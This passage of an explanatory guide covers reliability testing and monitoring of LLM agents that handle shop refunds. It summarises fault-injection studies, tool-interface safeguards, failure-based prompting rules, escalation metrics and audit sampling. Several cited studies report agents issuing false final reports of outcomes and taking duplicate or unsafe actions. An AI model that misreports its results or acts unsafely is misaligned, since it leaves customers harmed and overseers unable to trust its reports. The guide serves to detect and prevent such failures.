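| Absent reviewer | Leave an escalated case unanswered past its deadline | The payment stays on hold, and the customer gets the default |

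It should also cause some faults together, such as a missing model while the reviewer is away.

Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, show why a test has to check the quality of an agent's work as well as whether it finishes. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect agents to tools. The researchers put a program between the agents and their tools that could delay, drop or alter the tools' replies, and based its mix of faults on problem reports from 1,774 public projects. They ran 25 tasks with two open models and three agent frameworks. The faults cut the average score, assigned by another language model, from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, but the agents still completed 88% to 97% of their runs, depending on the model and framework. The larger and smaller models lost about the same share of their scores.

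In 55 of the 450 runs with the fault program switched on, no fault occurred, in some cases because the agent never called a tool. Including these runs made the faults look less harmful than they were, so a test should record whether each fault occurred. In the mix of faults, 91% were permanent and less than 1% were transient, because public problem reports mostly concern faults that persist. A team that wants to test its retries would have to add more transient faults.

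When testers set the chance of a fault, they should account for the length of the task. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) sets it separately for each step that uses a tool. At 10% per step, a task with ten such steps has a 65% chance of at least one fault. The study also matches the faults across the methods it compares, so that no method does better just because its runs were easier.

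### Testing the tools' interfaces

Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, used fault injection to test which features of a tool's interface help an agent continue safely. Each comparison changed only the interface and kept the task, fault, model and outside system the same. The averages below cover Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Fault | Feature added to the interface | Result |
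|---|---|---|
| An interruption during a call | A way to resume the same call | Recovery rose by 100 points |
| The running program loses its record of the call | A record that survives outside the program | Recovery rose by 100 points |
| The reply is lost after the action takes effect | Protection against repeating the action | Duplicate actions fell by 56.9 points |
| The data or the agent's permission changes before the action | A check at the moment of action | Unsafe actions fell by 50.0 points |
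| The tool reports the wrong outcome | A lookup of the actual outcome | False final reports fell by 27.8 points |

The gains of 100 points mainly show that the features work as designed, since an agent with no way to resume a call can't resume it. The results for duplicate and unsafe actions are more informative, although each has a margin of error of about 20 points. When Wang repeated these tests with a database that stored data permanently, the weaker interfaces led to nine duplicate actions and three unsafe ones, while the stronger interfaces led to none.

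These figures apply only when the fault occurs. Suppose the shop makes 10,000 payments a month and, for one in 1,000 of them, loses the reply after the money has been sent. A reduction of 56.9 percentage points would prevent about six double payments a month, worth roughly $455.

Wang's scoring has two features worth copying. It counts a refusal as correct when refusing was the safe choice, so an agent gains nothing by acting recklessly. Wang also first tested the scoring on known good and bad cases, because a count of zero unsafe actions might only mean that the detector was broken.

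A system that makes no duplicates may still fail to recover from a crash. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026), a preprint, reports trials in which an agent's software crashed just after an action had taken effect. With idempotency keys and a log but no lookup of the actual result, the software made no duplicates in 100 trials, but it never established whether the action had happened. The full system, which included the lookup, recovered in all 300 of its recovery trials but handled only about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest version. A shop should therefore measure unresolved cases and speed as well as duplicates.

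### Instructions based on past failures

Developers can also use failed runs to design better responses. In *FIRE*, Agarwal and Jain (2026) studied a coding agent's failures and wrote rules for recurring mistakes. In one run, the agent started a server, confirmed that it worked and ended its turn, but the server shut down when the agent's session ended. The new rule detects when the agent is about to stop in this situation and prompts it to restart the server separately and test it again.

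The rules might have helped just by interrupting the agent at a good moment. To check this, the researchers included a sham condition, in which general advice to review the work appeared at the same moments as the real instructions. GPT-5.6 Terra attempted each of 14 tasks that the rules covered twice.

| Condition | Successful attempts out of 28 |
|---|---|
| Rules based on past failures | 17 (61%) |
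| No intervention | 11 (39%) |
| General advice at the same moments | 10 (36%) |
| Instruction to verify the result | 11 (39%) |
| Instruction to reconsider the solution | 12 (43%) |

The 25-point difference between the real rules and the sham narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.061). The real rules had a clearer effect on the agent's behaviour. It followed the intended procedure in 22 of 24 attempts, compared with 11 to 14 in the other conditions. Ten of those 22 attempts still failed, so following the procedure wasn't always enough. The critic's warning in Vasudev and colleagues' experiment was also general, which may partly explain why it didn't help.

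With a separate set of rules for each model, the share of 87 command-line tasks that succeeded on both attempts rose from 50.6% to 54.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 55.2% to 60.9% for Terra and from 64.4% to 73.6% for Sol. Sol's rules were broad. They intervened on 81 tasks and raised its costs by 48%, while Terra's intervened on 15 tasks and raised costs by 1%.

The Terra results also show how much an agent's results can vary by chance. Terra did better on 21 tasks and worse on 11, but the rules were triggered on only 15, so at least 17 of those 32 changes happened without intervention. A pilot that compares one run with the response and one without would count such changes as recoveries and disruptions. The shop should also run the agent twice without the response, to see how many results change by chance.

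Agarwal and Jain wrote the rules after studying failures on the same set of tasks, so the experiment doesn't show how well the rules work on other tasks. They also co-founded the company that makes the software they used.

### What to measure in use

Once the system is handling real cases, the shop can track the following measures. Accepted cases are those that the system decides by itself.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How to read a change |
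|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Accepted cases as a share of all cases | A rise may mean a better agent or an overconfident one |
| Errors among accepted cases | Share of wrong decisions in a random sample | A rise means that the agent is accepting cases it shouldn't, or has become less accurate |
| Needless escalations | Share of escalated cases that the agent would have decided correctly | A rise may mean that the threshold is too strict |
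| Missed escalations | Share of accepted cases that the agent got wrong and a reviewer would have got right | A rise may mean that the threshold is too lax |
| Waiting time | Time from escalation to decision, both typical and for the slowest 5% | A rise means that the queue is growing or the reviews are taking longer |
| Reviewers' reversals | Share of the agent's proposals that reviewers change | A fall may mean a better agent or less careful reviewers |
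| Fallback use | Share of cases that the fallback decides | A rise may reveal a fault in the main method |

To count needless escalations, the system has to record what it would have decided in each case it escalates. The shop shouldn't aim for zero needless escalations, because at the earlier prices even a refund that is 90% likely to be right is worth sending to the clerk, although nine out of ten such reviews will only confirm the agent's answer.

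An intervention during a run can also be needless because the agent would have corrected itself. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents working on computers and websites. The agents corrected 725 of them without help, typically within two or three steps. The researchers then built a program to predict which errors would persist. On the computer tasks, 28% to 30% of its alarms were needless, and it missed 25% to 41% of the persistent errors, depending on the agent's model. The researchers didn't test whether acting on the predictions improved the results.

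If reviewers start overturning fewer of the agent's proposals, the shop can find out why by mixing in old cases where it knows the agent's proposal was wrong. A reviewer who approves half of those has stopped checking carefully.

### Sampling the accepted cases

Reviewers already see the escalated cases, but nobody checks an accepted case unless the shop selects it for review. Complaints won't reveal all the errors, since a customer who receives money she wasn't owed has no reason to complain.

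Suppose a clerk checks 300 randomly chosen accepted cases and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and at any higher rate it would be smaller. The shop can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. In general, n checks without an error give an upper limit of about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 such checks. One error among the 300 would raise the limit from about 1% to about 1.6%.

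At $4 each, 300 checks cost $1,200. If the agent accepts 8,500 requests a month, even a 1% error rate means 85 wrong refunds, which cost $6,800.

The calculation assumes that the clerk recognises every error. If she notices only half of them, the limit doubles to about 2%. As in other reviews, she should decide the sampled cases before she sees the agent's answers.

The limit also applies only to the average error rate across all accepted cases. If 5% of those cases involve expensive phones, the sample will contain about 15 of them, and finding no errors in those 15 shows only that the error rate for expensive phones is below about 18%. The shop should take a separate, larger sample of the cases where mistakes cost most.

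### Measuring again after a change

A threshold that suits one model may not suit its replacement. Models differ widely in how sure they must be before they act rather than escalate, and in how they respond to help. In Wang's tests, looking up the actual outcome cut false reports by 35 points for Qwen and 48 for DeepSeek, but made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already more cautious in its reports. In Vasudev and colleagues' experiment, recalibrating the critic's scores reduced its interventions by 71% with GLM-4.7 and by 3% with MiniMax-M2.1.

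A change of prompt can matter as much, as in RetryBench, where relabelling a key changed which one a model chose.

The workload can change while the model and prompt stay the same. Suppose the agent is right on 95% of the requests it accepts. The shop then begins to sell a new type of product, which soon accounts for a fifth of those requests. The agent's confidence is just as high on the new product, but it is right only 70% of the time. Its accuracy on accepted requests falls to 90%, and errors now cost $8 per case on average, more than the $5.60 for a review. Coverage might not change, so the shop could miss the problem unless it checks a sample of accepted cases. Sending only requests about the new product to the clerk would solve the problem and let the agent keep handling the other four fifths.

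Before switching to a new version, the shop can run it on recent requests without letting it act, repeat the fault tests, and then give it a small share of live cases. Small samples will catch only large changes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 2% to 4%, the shop needs about 1,140 checked cases from each version. The shop also can't count the old version's 300 clean checks toward the new one.

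Wang warns that a model that a company rents over the internet may start behaving differently even if its name stays the same. The shop should therefore run a fixed set of test cases at regular intervals, even when it has changed nothing itself.
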